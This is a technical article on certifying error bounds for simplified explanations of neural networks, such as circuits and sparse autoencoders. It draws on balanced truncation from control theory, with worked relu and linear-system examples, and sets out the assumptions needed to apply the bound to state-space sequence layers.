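# Certified error bounds for simplified explanations of neural network computation

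## What would a certificate for a simplified explanation have to say?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers describe what some of a network's parts do and offer the description as an explanation of a behaviour. Because networks are large and useful descriptions are short, almost every explanation leaves out most of the network. For example, a researcher may trace a grammatical skill of a language model to a few dozen of its parts and set the rest aside. To estimate how much the rest could change the output, researchers usually run the simplified model on some inputs, compare its outputs with the original's, and report the average difference.

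A certificate is a checked statement that the error of a simplification stays below a stated number under stated conditions. Control engineers have had such statements for simplified linear systems since the 1980s. Certificates for neural networks are recent, and most cover small networks or narrow sets of inputs.

### Networks, circuits and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. A basic layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{relu}(s) = \max(0, s)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each sum together with its nonlinearity is called a neuron, and its output on a given input is its activation. Transformers, the networks behind language models, alternate these basic layers, called MLP (multilayer perceptron)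 layers, with attention layers. Attention layers are made up of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The network's final outputs are logits, one score for each possible answer or next token (a word or piece of a word). A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the explanation, produces a given behaviour. The components may be neurons, filters, attention heads or the connections between them, and everything outside the circuit counts as discarded. Some circuits are small enough to draw in full. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. One of their circuits has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and closes a string with the same kind of quotation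 mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect the opening quotation mark and its kind, and one attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

Neurons in ordinary networks are less obliging, since many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Hence the second style of explanation, in terms of features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, set out, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $h$, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation $x'$:

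$$h = \mathrm{relu}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{dec}\,h$$

The vector $h$ is longer than $x$, and a penalty during training keeps most of its entries at zero on any one input. A transcoder applies the same idea to a layer's computation instead of its activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer that approximates the original layer's computation with few units active at a time.

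A circuit or dictionary cannot be run on its own, because the components that remain still need inputs from the ones that were discarded. Patching supplies these inputs by replacing the activations of discarded components with chosen values, such as zero, an average over many inputs, or the values from a different input. Researchers call this ablation when the aim is to remove the components' contribution. With an SAE, $x'$ replaces $x$, so the discarded part is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A transcoder's output replaces the layer's output in the same way. In each case the result is a second network, $f_C$, which accepts the same inputs as the original $f$ and can run beside it.

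A simplified version of a model can behave quite differently from the original. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test on GPT-4 in which swapping in a dictionary of 16 million features raised the model's loss (its average penalty for poor predictions) to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with features and got the same most likely next token on half of their test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was very confident, so this figure understates the overall agreement a little, but they also note that errors can compound from layer to layer.

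### The basic inequality

The plainest certificate has this form: for every input $z$ in a domain $Z$,

$$\| f_C(z) - f(z) \| \le \delta$$

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls a circuit input-robust if it meets this condition when the discarded activations are fixed at a chosen vector $\alpha$ and $Z$ is made up of small balls around chosen inputs.

A network with one input and two units is enough to see what the condition involves. Let

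$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + 10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$$

on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the circuit keep only the first unit, with the second patched to zero. Then $f_C(x) = x$, and the error is $10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$. It is zero up to 0.9 and then climbs in a straight line. At $x = 1$ the network gives 2, the circuit gives 1, and the error is 1.

So for the same circuit, the smallest true $\delta$ is 0 on $[0, 0.9]$, 1 on $[0, 1]$, and 11 on $[0, 2]$. An extreme case is the "local replacement model" of Ameisen and colleagues, who take one prompt, freeze the attention patterns at their values on it, and add correction terms equal to the features' errors on it. The outputs then match exactly, so $\delta$ is 0 by construction. But $Z$ is a single point, so the bound doesn't cover any other prompt. They compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function closely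 near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

### What the discarded parts are set to

The worst error also depends on the value patched in for the discarded unit. In the two-unit network, that unit's average activation over $[0, 1]$ is 0.005. Patching with this average adds 0.05 to the circuit's output everywhere and lowers the worst error to 0.95. Patching with 0.05 lowers it to 0.5, the best any constant can do. However, the circuit is then wrong by 0.5 on nine-tenths of the interval, where it was previously exact.

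In real networks, the choice of patch can determine which circuit counts as correct. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in a patching test, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices alike. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The program uses one connection only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Patching that connection with activations from another input preserves the positions, so the circuit can omit the connection, but patching with zeros erases them, so the circuit has to include it.

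In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of patch can distort a comparison between circuits. They made many variants, all of the same size, of a published circuit for completing a span of years with a later year. When they compared pairs of variants, the usual score was better for the variant that did worse on fresh prompts in 4.4% of pairs when the patch used activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when it used zeros. Their check on fresh prompts also used activations from other prompts, which favours that patch. Even so, the score depends so heavily on the patch that it means little unless the patch is reported with it.

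One remedy is to require the error to stay small for a range of patches. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if, for each of a set of reference inputs, the inequality holds for every combination of values the discarded components can take as the network's input varies over $Z$. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation" that gives the unexplained parts whichever values hurt performance most. Such requirements are much harder to meet than the usual ones. Gao and colleagues froze discarded nodes at their average over the training data, which they concede is a weaker test than letting each node take any value it showed in training. In early trials, they found the stronger test much harder to pass.

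### What is compared, and in what units

The inequality compares a simplified model with the original, but a guarantee can concern something else. Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on how often the original network gives the right answer. In their main task, the network must output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and they use an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies the choice of components. Its method reruns a circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsets of the example inputs and keeps the components on which the runs agree. With a stated confidence, none of those decisions would change if someone added, removed or swapped up to a given number of examples. This guarantee does not limit how far the circuit's output can be from the network's.

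A circuit can agree with its model even when the model is wrong. Another circuit from Gao and colleagues tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The average shrinks as the list grows, and they correctly predicted from the circuit that the full model would choose the wrong closing bracket on long lists. An accuracy guarantee based on short lists would fail on long ones, though the circuit might still match its model closely there.

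A certificate must also state the units of its error. The most direct measure is the distance between logits, and bounding it can also guarantee matching decisions. If no logit moves by more than $\delta$, and the model's top logit leads the others by more than $2\delta$, the circuit makes the same choice as the model. But matching decisions don't imply a small logit error. Suppose that an output above 0.5 means "yes" for both the two-unit network and its circuit. They then agree on every input in $[0, 1]$, although their outputs differ by as much as 1. With a threshold of 1.5, they disagree on every input above about 0.955, because the circuit's output never exceeds 1.5.

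Interpretability researchers often prefer a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ to a network $N$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. The quantity $m$ is the gap between two logits, one for the right answer and one for the answer that a contrasting input would call for. A score of 1 means that the circuit and the network have the same gap. All the other logits are free to differ, and if $m$ is an average over prompts, an overshoot on one prompt can cancel a shortfall on the next.

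### Every input, or most of them

A worst-case bound holds for every input in the domain. A statistical bound is based on random samples and limits an average or a frequency with a stated confidence. For example, if 100 inputs drawn at random from some distribution all pass a test, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3% of inputs from that distribution would fail it. This bound doesn't limit how badly those inputs might fail. In the two-unit network, with inputs spread evenly over $[0, 1]$, the average error is 0.05, a twentieth of the worst-case error.

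An average can cover every possible input rather than a sample. Gross and colleagues prove a bound on their network's accuracy over all of its roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The bound still permits errors on individual inputs, so it is not a worst-case bound in the sense above.

In at least one well-studied circuit, the worst case is far from the average. The circuit is in GPT-2, an early language model, and supplies the recipient's name in sentences where one person gives something to another. The researchers who found it reported that it recovers, on average, 87% of the full model's logit gap. Miller and colleagues found that it failed to match the model on many individual sentences. Scores for single prompts varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They urge researchers to report the worst case along with the mean.

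### Bounds before and after the fact

Some bounds can be computed before running the reduced model. In the two-unit network, the discarded unit can reach at most 0.1 on $[0, 1]$ and its outgoing weight is 10, so dropping it changes the output by at most 1. This bound takes one multiplication to compute and could guide the choice of what to drop. But such bounds have to assume that the errors from the discarded parts add up rather than cancel. If we add a third unit, $-10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$, and discard it as well, the same arithmetic gives a bound of 2, even though the true error is zero everywhere because the two discarded units cancel. Across many layers, this overestimation can make a bound vacuous, meaning true but too loose to be informative, such as "accuracy is at least 0%".

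Other bounds come from examining a particular circuit after it has been chosen. Hadad and colleagues fix a candidate circuit and its patch, then give both the circuit and the network to a verifier, a program that proves or refutes a property over a whole continuous set of inputs. A verifier can account for cancellation, so the bound may be much tighter. But it applies only to that circuit, so each new candidate needs a new computation.

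### Why passing tests is not a bound

If a researcher tests the two-unit circuit at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, all ten tests show zero error, but the error at $x = 1$ is still 1. Raising the discarded unit's weight from 10 to 10,000 leaves the ten results unchanged but increases the error at $x = 1$ to 1,000. An upper limit can't be calculated from the test results alone, because they are compatible with an error of any size.

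One more test, at $x = 1$, would expose this circuit, but a finer grid does not remove the problem, because three relu units can form a spike of any height between any two neighbouring test points. Random inputs are more likely to catch wide faults than narrow ones. Ten random inputs would all miss the faulty tenth of the interval about 35% of the time, and a hundred would almost never all miss it. If the fault occupied only the last thousandth, with a weight of 1,000 so that the error at $x = 1$ was still 1, a hundred random inputs would all miss it about 90% of the time.

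Researchers nonetheless usually test circuits on samples. Geng and colleagues score each circuit on 100 prompts, with three sets of replacement activations per prompt, and average the divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Mueller and colleagues use larger sets of prompts with fixed contrasting inputs. Such tests can reveal a bad circuit and are a reasonable way to compare candidates. But the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, which may be larger. Hadad and colleagues found that circuits that had passed sampled tests in small image classifiers often failed when the input changed slightly.

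To get a bound from test results, we also need a limit on how fast the error can grow between tests. In this example, the weights imply that the error can rise by at most 10 per unit change in $x$. The error is zero at $x = 0.9$, and $x = 1$ is 0.1 away, so the error cannot exceed 1 anywhere on the interval. The factor of 10 is the discarded part's gain, which is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a difference between two inputs.

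## How does control theory bound the effect of discarded states in a linear system?

Control engineers also bound the gain of an error when they simplify a model. They model systems such as electrical circuits, flexible beams and chemical processes (Scherpen, 2023, *(Nonlinear) balanced truncation*), and the models can have up to millions of internal variables (Zhang and Li, 2024, *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation*). Models of that size are slow to simulate and hard to design a controller around. Balanced truncation ranks the variables by their effect from input to output and drops the weakest. For a stable linear system, an engineer can calculate a bound on the resulting error before running the smaller model.

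Gugercin and Antoulas, in *A survey of model reduction by balanced truncation and some new results*, credit Mullis and Roberts with balanced truncation and Moore, whose paper appeared in 1981, with introducing it to control theory. The error bound followed in 1984. According to Stanford's *Engr210a Lecture 11* (2001), Dale Enns proved it first, in his Stanford doctoral thesis, and Keith Glover proved it independently in Cambridge.

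### States, inputs and gain

The method applies to systems of the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

Here $u(t)$ is the input signal, $y(t)$ is the output signal, and $x(t)$ is a list of $n$ numbers called states. The states hold all the information about past inputs that affects future outputs. The fixed matrix $A$ describes how the states decay and influence one another, $B$ describes how the input changes them, and $C$ describes how they combine into the output. The states start at zero, and in a stable system they decay toward zero once the input stops.

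The size of a signal $u$ is $\|u\| = \sqrt{\int u(t)^2\,dt}$, and the square of the size is the signal's energy. The gain of a system with input $u$ and output $y$ is the largest ratio $\|y\|/\|u\|$ over all inputs of finite energy. For a linear system, the gain equals the largest factor by which the system amplifies any sine wave, so an engineer can search for the worst input one frequency at a time.

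A reduced model has the same form but only $r < n$ states. If we feed both models the same input and subtract their outputs, the combination is a linear system whose output is the error. Its gain is written $\|G - G_r\|$, where $G$ is the full system and $G_r$ is the reduced one.

### Two measures of a state

The choice of which states to discard should depend on both how easily the input moves them and how much they affect the output. Using only one of these criteria can give a very poor approximation. Stanford's *Engr210a Lecture 10* (2001) gives a two-state example in which the combinations of states that the input reaches most easily are nearly the ones that produce the least output.

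The controllability Gramian $P$ measures how cheaply an input can reach a state. Starting from zero, the least input energy that brings the system to state $x_0$ is $x_0^T P^{-1} x_0$. The observability Gramian $Q$ measures how much output a state produces. If the system starts at $x_0$ and receives no further input, its output has energy $x_0^T Q x_0$. Finding these matrices takes no simulation, because they are the solutions of two linear equations, named after Lyapunov:

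$$AP + PA^T + BB^T = 0, \qquad A^TQ + QA + C^TC = 0$$

With a single state, we can solve these by hand. Let $dx/dt = -ax + bu$ and $y = cx$, with $a > 0$. Then $P = b^2/2a$ and $Q = c^2/2a$. Measuring the state in units ten times smaller multiplies $P$ by 100 and divides $Q$ by 100, so neither number means much alone. Their product doesn't change. It is the output energy that the state releases divided by the input energy needed to reach it, and its square root,

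$$\sigma = \sqrt{PQ} = \frac{|bc|}{2a},$$

is the corresponding ratio of signal sizes.

This example also explains a factor of 2 in the theorem below. Under a constant input of 1, the state settles at $b/a$ and the output at $bc/a$, which has magnitude $2\sigma$. Dropping the only state leaves a model that always outputs zero, so the error gain is $2\sigma$. The number $\sigma$ is smaller because it compares the input only with the output produced after the input stops, whereas the gain also includes output produced while the input is running.

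### Balancing and truncating

With many states, $P$ and $Q$ are matrices, and both change if we describe the system in new coordinates $z = Tx$. $P$ becomes $TPT^T$ and $Q$ becomes $T^{-T}QT^{-1}$, so their product becomes $T(PQ)T^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues as $PQ$. The square roots of those eigenvalues are the Hankel singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n > 0$. They are named after the Hankel operator, which maps inputs before time zero to outputs after it.

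Balancing means choosing $T$ so that both Gramians become the same diagonal matrix, $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$. Zhang and Li give a recipe. Factor the Gramians as $P = SS^T$ and $Q = RR^T$, then compute the singular value decomposition $S^TR = U\Sigma V^T$, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The new coordinates are

$$T = \Sigma^{-1/2}V^TR^T$$

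and the system's matrices become $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$. Nothing has been lost so far, since the balanced system turns every input into the same output as before. But the two rankings now agree. A state with a small $\sigma_i$ is both expensive to reach and weak in its effect on the output.

Truncation keeps the first $r$ balanced states. We split the balanced matrices into blocks,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & A_{12} \\ A_{21} & A_{22} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} C_1 & C_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

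and use $A_{11}$, $B_1$ and $C_1$ as the reduced model. This amounts to patching the discarded states with zero. The upper left block of each Lyapunov equation involves only the kept matrices, so the reduced model is itself balanced, with Hankel singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$. It is also stable as long as $\sigma_r$ is strictly larger than $\sigma_{r+1}$.

### The twice-the-tail bound

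Liljegren-Sailer (2022), in *Effective error estimation for model reduction with inhomogeneous initial conditions*, states the theorem in terms of signals. If $\hat{y}$ is the reduced model's output, then for every input of finite energy,

$$\|y - \hat{y}\| \le 2(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|u\|$$

When several discarded states share the same value, the sum needs to include that value only once. The inequality relates the size of the error to the size of the input, so the factor must be squared to compare their energies. For example, an error gain of 0.2 means that the error has at most 4% of the input's energy.

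The proof removes one value at a time, starting with the smallest. The hard step is showing that removing the last state causes an error gain of at most $2\sigma_n$. Stanford's version adds an extra input and output to the error system, chosen so that the enlarged system amplifies sine waves of every frequency by exactly $2\sigma_n$. The error system is part of this enlarged system and can't have a larger gain than the whole, so its gain is at most $2\sigma_n$.

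The model with $n-1$ states is balanced and has the remaining Hankel singular values, so the same argument applies to it, and removing its last state introduces an error with gain at most $2\sigma_{n-1}$. After $n-r$ steps, the total error is the sum of the differences between successive models. By the triangle inequality, its gain is at most the sum of their gains, which is at most $2(\sigma_{r+1} + \cdots + \sigma_n)$.

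### A two-state example

Take the system

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.909 \\ -0.909 & -5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where 0.909 stands for $1/1.1$. Because $A$ is symmetric and $C$ is the transpose of $B$, the two Lyapunov equations are identical. Their solution is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$. The diagonal entries of the equation read $2(-0.5)(1) + 1 = 0$ and $2(-5)(0.1) + 1 = 0$, and the other two read $-0.909 \times (0.1 + 1) + 1 = 0$. So the system is already balanced, with $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.1$.

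Dropping the second state leaves $dx_1/dt = -0.5x_1 + u$ and $y = x_1$. By the theorem, the error gain is at most $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. Now apply a constant input of 1 and wait. In the full system the states settle at 2.44 and $-0.24$, and the output at 2.2. The one-state model settles at 2.0. The error of 0.2 equals the bound exactly. (An input that stays on forever has infinite energy, but one that switches off after a long time does not, and its error ratio approaches 0.2 as that time grows.)

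Discarding the second state changes the output in two ways. It removes that state's direct contribution of $-0.24$, which raises the output by 0.24. The second state had also been raising the first, which now settles at 2.0 instead of 2.44 and so lowers the output by 0.44. The net change is $-0.2$. Considering only the direct effect would give the wrong size and sign for the error, and the bound is useful partly because it covers both effects.

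### How tight the bound is

Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the Tigthness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, note that the error always equals the bound when only one Hankel singular value is dropped. For systems with one input and one output, they also show that the bound is exact for any number of discarded states whose "sign parameters" are the same. Each balanced state has a sign parameter $s_i = \pm 1$, and under a constant input of 1, the system's output settles at $2(s_1\sigma_1 + \dots + s_n\sigma_n)$. In the two-state example, both signs are positive, and the formula gives 2.2.

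Reiter and colleagues construct a system with Hankel singular values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and signs $+$, $+$, $-$ and $-$. The table compares the bound with the true error gain for each size of reduced model.

| States kept | True error gain | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 2.22 |

The bound exceeds the true error only in the last row. The three states discarded there have mixed signs, so they partly cancel and the true error is $2(1 - 0.1 - 0.01)$, while the bound adds all three magnitudes. The two cancelling relu units were a more extreme case of the same problem.

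With several inputs, the upper bound can be looser even for symmetric systems. In *A lower bound for the balanced truncation error for MIMO systems*, Opmeer and Reis (2014) prove that, for a class of systems that includes these, the true error is at least 2/*m* times the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values, where *m* is the number of inputs and repeated values are counted each time they occur.

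An example from Stanford has seven states, with Hankel singular values 0.1793, 0.1789, 0.1077, 0.1076, 0.00076, 0.00008 and 0.00003. Keeping four states gives a bound of 0.0017 and a true error gain of 0.0014. Keeping two gives a bound of 0.4322 and a true gain of 0.2153, so the bound is about twice the true gain. The values drop sharply after the fourth, so four is a natural number of states to keep, and this is clear before anyone builds a reduced model. According to Gugercin and Antoulas, the values fall off very rapidly in many systems, which is why the method often removes a large share of the states with little error.

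### What no smaller model can do

The Hankel singular values also limit every competing model. For any linear model with $r$ states, however it was found,

$$\|G - G_r\| \ge \sigma_{r+1}$$

Stanford proves this with the Hankel operator. A model with $r$ states carries all its information about past inputs in $r$ numbers. Some nonzero combination of the $r+1$ independent past inputs that most strongly affect the full system's future output leaves all $r$ numbers at zero, so the reduced model outputs nothing after time zero. The full system still produces an output at least $\sigma_{r+1}$ times the size of that combined input, so the reduced model's error is at least that large.

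For the two-state example, the error gain of any one-state model is therefore at least 0.1. Truncation gives 0.2, at most twice the smallest possible error. Optimal Hankel-norm approximation achieves 0.1 by choosing a different one-state model and adding a constant multiple of the input directly to the output. Its general error bound is $\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n$, half that of truncation. Glover later wrote in *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations* (1989) that truncation had not been shown to be optimal in any sense, but that both methods were close to optimal in gain.

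A lower bound of this kind would be valuable in interpretability. When a circuit with 12 components fails a test, researchers cannot tell from the failure alone whether they chose the wrong 12 or whether no 12 would pass. For a linear system, every model with 12 states has an error of at least $\sigma_{13}$. If $\sigma_{13}$ is above the tolerable error, searching for a better model of that size is pointless.

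### Patching with something other than zero

Truncation sets the discarded states to zero. An alternative, singular perturbation, sets them to the values they would settle at if the kept states and the input were held constant. An engineer finds these values by setting the discarded states' rates of change to zero and solving for the discarded states.

In the two-state example, this replaces $x_2$ with $0.2u - 0.18x_1$. For a constant input, the resulting one-state model reaches exactly the right final output, 2.2. Its errors appear on fast inputs because the term $0.2u$ passes straight through to the output. A very rapid sine wave therefore comes out at a fifth of its size, whereas the full system responds too slowly to transmit it. The error gain is again 0.2. Truncation, by contrast, has its largest error on constant inputs and almost none on very fast ones.

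The twice-the-tail bound holds for both methods. Reiter and colleagues show that it is exact for singular perturbation under the same condition on signs. The choice of method therefore determines which inputs produce the largest errors, but not the guaranteed limit. An engineer who expects slowly changing inputs has good reason to prefer singular perturbation.

### Why the result is a model for interpretability

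The bound depends only on $A$, $B$ and $C$. Computing the Hankel singular values requires the whole system, but once they are known, the bound for any $r$ is twice the sum of the discarded ones. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* points out that an engineer can either choose the number of states and calculate the bound, or set the largest tolerable error and find how many states to keep. In the seven-state example, a tolerance of 0.01 means keeping four states. For neural networks, by contrast, researchers typically choose a circuit first and measure its error afterwards.

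The bound also holds for every input of finite energy, so it doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs or on future inputs resembling past ones. Even an adversary who knows both models can't find one that violates it. In the inequality $\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta$, the domain $Z$ would contain all these inputs, and $\delta$ would grow in proportion to the size of the input. The bound requires strong assumptions, chiefly that the system is linear and stable and starts from zero.

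A small bound can still hide a large relative error, because the theorem compares the error with the input and not with the output. Feed the two-state example a sine wave $\sin(50t)$. The full system amplifies it by 0.04 and the truncated one by 0.02. The error gain is only 0.02, well inside the bound of 0.2, yet the reduced model has lost half of the output. Anyone who cares about faint responses needs a different guarantee. Gugercin and Antoulas describe one, called stochastic balancing, which limits the error relative to the system's own response. It replaces the Hankel singular values with another set of numbers, $\mu_i$, each below 1 for the discarded states, and the bound becomes

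$$\prod_{i=r+1}^{n} \frac{1+\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} - 1$$

when all the $\mu_i$ are distinct. This version requires a system with as many outputs as inputs and an invertible direct path from one to the other.

Computation time is also a limit, because solving for the Gramians takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the work by eight. For very large systems, engineers use approximate Gramians instead. Zhang and Li note that the classical bound then no longer strictly applies, and they derive replacements that include the approximation error.

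### Balanced states are mixtures

Balancing makes the states harder to interpret, because the matrix $T$ generally turns each one into a weighted sum of all the original states. In a circuit whose original states are the voltages across individual capacitors and the currents through individual coils, for example, a balanced state generally mixes all of them.

The two-state example shows what this can cost. Suppose that an engineer had originally built the system from two separate parts,

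$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = -0.32z_1 + 0.79u, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -5.18z_2 + 1.17u, \qquad y = 0.79z_1 + 1.17z_2$$

Apart from rounding, these equations describe the same system in other coordinates. They are easier to read because $z_1$ responds slowly, $z_2$ responds quickly, and neither affects the other. The first balanced state is $x_1 = 0.98z_1 + 0.19z_2$, which is mostly the slow part with some of the fast part mixed in. Keeping only $x_1$ gives an error gain of 0.2, while the more readable model, which keeps only $z_1$, gives 0.27, about a third higher. With hundreds of states, the weights could be spread much more evenly, and a balanced state might have no recognisable meaning.

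Circuits of neurons or attention heads use the network's original coordinates, while SAEs change coordinates to find features that people can interpret. Balancing ranks directions only by how strongly they connect input to output, so a good reduction may not be interpretable.

Zhang and Li prove that the reduced model's input-output behaviour depends only on the spaces used to project the system, not on the coordinates chosen within them. After truncation, we can therefore rewrite the $r$ surviving states in whatever coordinates are easiest to interpret, without changing the error or its bound. But this can't bring back an original state that the truncation has partly removed. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) truncates linear systems inside neural networks, then changes coordinates again to restore a diagonal $A$ where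 the network's design requires one.

To keep chosen original states intact, an engineer can use what Stanford calls generalized Gramians. These satisfy the Lyapunov equations with "$\le 0$" in place of "$= 0$", which allows many solutions. If both Gramians can be diagonal in the original coordinates, balancing rescales the states without mixing them. The twice-the-tail bound still holds, with the generalized values $\gamma_i$ in place of $\sigma_i$. The guarantee is usually weaker because $\gamma_i \ge \sigma_i$. Some systems have no diagonal solution, but the system above with slow and fast parts does, and diagonal Gramians can certify the removal of the fast part with a bound as close as we like to the true error of 0.27.

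## What does the linear bound assume, and which neural networks satisfy it?

The twice-the-tail bound assumes a linear, stable system whose coefficients stay fixed over time and whose states start at zero. It also assumes that the Hankel singular values come from exact Gramians, and it limits only the total energy of the error. Most neural networks are not linear, so the theorem does not apply to them as a whole. But some layers in state-space sequence models can meet all these conditions, and researchers have tried balanced truncation on several of them.

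Text arrives one token at a time, so these layers use a step-by-step version of the equations:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + Du_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the vector for the $k$-th token, and $D$ passes the input straight to the output. The theorem has the same form, with sums over steps in place of integrals over time. Stability now means that every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1, and the controllability Gramian $P$ solves $APA^T - P + BB^T = 0$. For a single state with coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$, the Hankel singular value is $|bc|/(1-a^2)$.

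### Linearity and fixed coefficients

In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate responses. The proof of the bound relies on both properties because it treats the difference between two models as a linear system with its own gain.

A small nonlinear term can make the bound false. Take

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + x^3 + u, \qquad y = x$$

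While $x$ is small, the cubic term is negligible, so the system behaves like a linear one with a Hankel singular value of 1/2 and a gain of 1. But if a brief, strong input pushes $x$ past 1, then $x$ keeps growing after the input stops. A Gramian computed from the behaviour near zero doesn't capture this growth.

A linear system can also fail if its coefficients change from step to step. Suppose one matrix turns the state $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_2, 0)$ and another turns it into $(0, 2x_1)$. Each matrix is stable alone, because applying it twice gives zero. But if the system alternates between them, the state $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$, then $(0, 4)$, and keeps quadrupling every two steps. The system is still linear when engineers know the schedule of changes in advance, and they can compute Gramians that vary with it, but it is no longer linear when the changes depend on the input.

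### Stability

A unit that keeps a running total of its inputs has infinite gain. Let its state follow $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$ and its output be $y_k = x_k$. A single input of 1 raises the total from 0 to 1, where it stays, so an input with energy 1 produces an output with infinite energy. The Lyapunov equation for this unit has no solution, and the theorem gives no bound for dropping the unit.

A leaky counter that retains 99.9% of its count at each step is stable, so the theorem applies to dropping a state with such a long memory. However, the counter's Hankel singular value is $1/(1 - 0.999^2)$, or about 500, and its gain is 1,000, so the bound will be large unless the state's input or output weights are tiny.

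Suitable coordinates split a system with a true counter into a stable part and an unstable part that do not affect each other. An engineer can then keep an exact copy of the unstable part and truncate only the stable part. The unstable part contributes equally to the outputs of the full and reduced models, so it cancels when we subtract them. The error comes only from the stable part, which the theorem covers.

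### Starting from zero

The bound is proportional to the size of the input, so with no input it gives an error of zero. That is wrong if the system starts in a state that truncation has removed. For example, if the earlier two-state system, with Hankel singular values 1 and 0.1, starts at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ and receives no input, its output has energy 0.1 and therefore size 0.32. The one-state model starts at zero and outputs nothing, so the error also has size 0.32.

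Schröder and Voigt (2022), in *Balanced Truncation Model Reduction with A Priori Error Bounds for LTI Systems*, repair this for linear time-invariant (LTI) systems, meaning linear systems with fixed coefficients. They subtract a fading copy of the initial state $x_0$ and work with

$$\tilde{x}(t) = x(t) - e^{-\alpha t}x_0$$

for some positive $\alpha$. The new state starts at zero and obeys the original equation with one extra input term, $(A + \alpha I)x_0e^{-\alpha t}$. An earlier method subtracted $x_0$ itself, which amounts to adding an input that stays on forever. Such an input has infinite energy, so the theorem gives no bound. The fading input has finite energy, and the ordinary theorem applies.

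In one version of their method, Schröder and Voigt reduce the response to the input and the response to the initial state separately, with $k$ and $\ell$ states. They prove that

$$\|y - \hat{y}\| \le 2(\sigma_{k+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\|u\| + 2(\theta_{\ell+1} + \dots + \theta_n)\|z_0\|$$

The $\theta_i$ are the Hankel singular values of a second system, in which the extra term acts as the input. The vector $z_0$ gives the initial state's coordinates in a small, known set of directions. An engineer can calculate both tails before building the reduced model. The earlier bounds reviewed in the paper required the reduced model first, and they raised the tail for the initial state to the power 2/3 or 1/2, which makes a small tail contribute more to the bound.

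Sequence models usually meet this condition because they set the state to zero at the start of a text. The condition would fail if someone switched from the full model to the reduced one partway through.

### Exact Gramians

For very large systems, engineers approximate the Gramians with products of thin matrices. This works because the Gramians usually have only a few significant directions, as Zhang and Li explain. However, the classical bound no longer strictly applies when the Gramians are approximated.

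State-space layers are small enough to avoid this problem, since each of their linear systems typically has at most a few hundred states. Many of them also have a diagonal $A$, with entries $\lambda_i$, and then each entry of the Gramian takes a single division:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{(BB^*)_{ij}}{1 - \lambda_i\bar{\lambda}_j}$$

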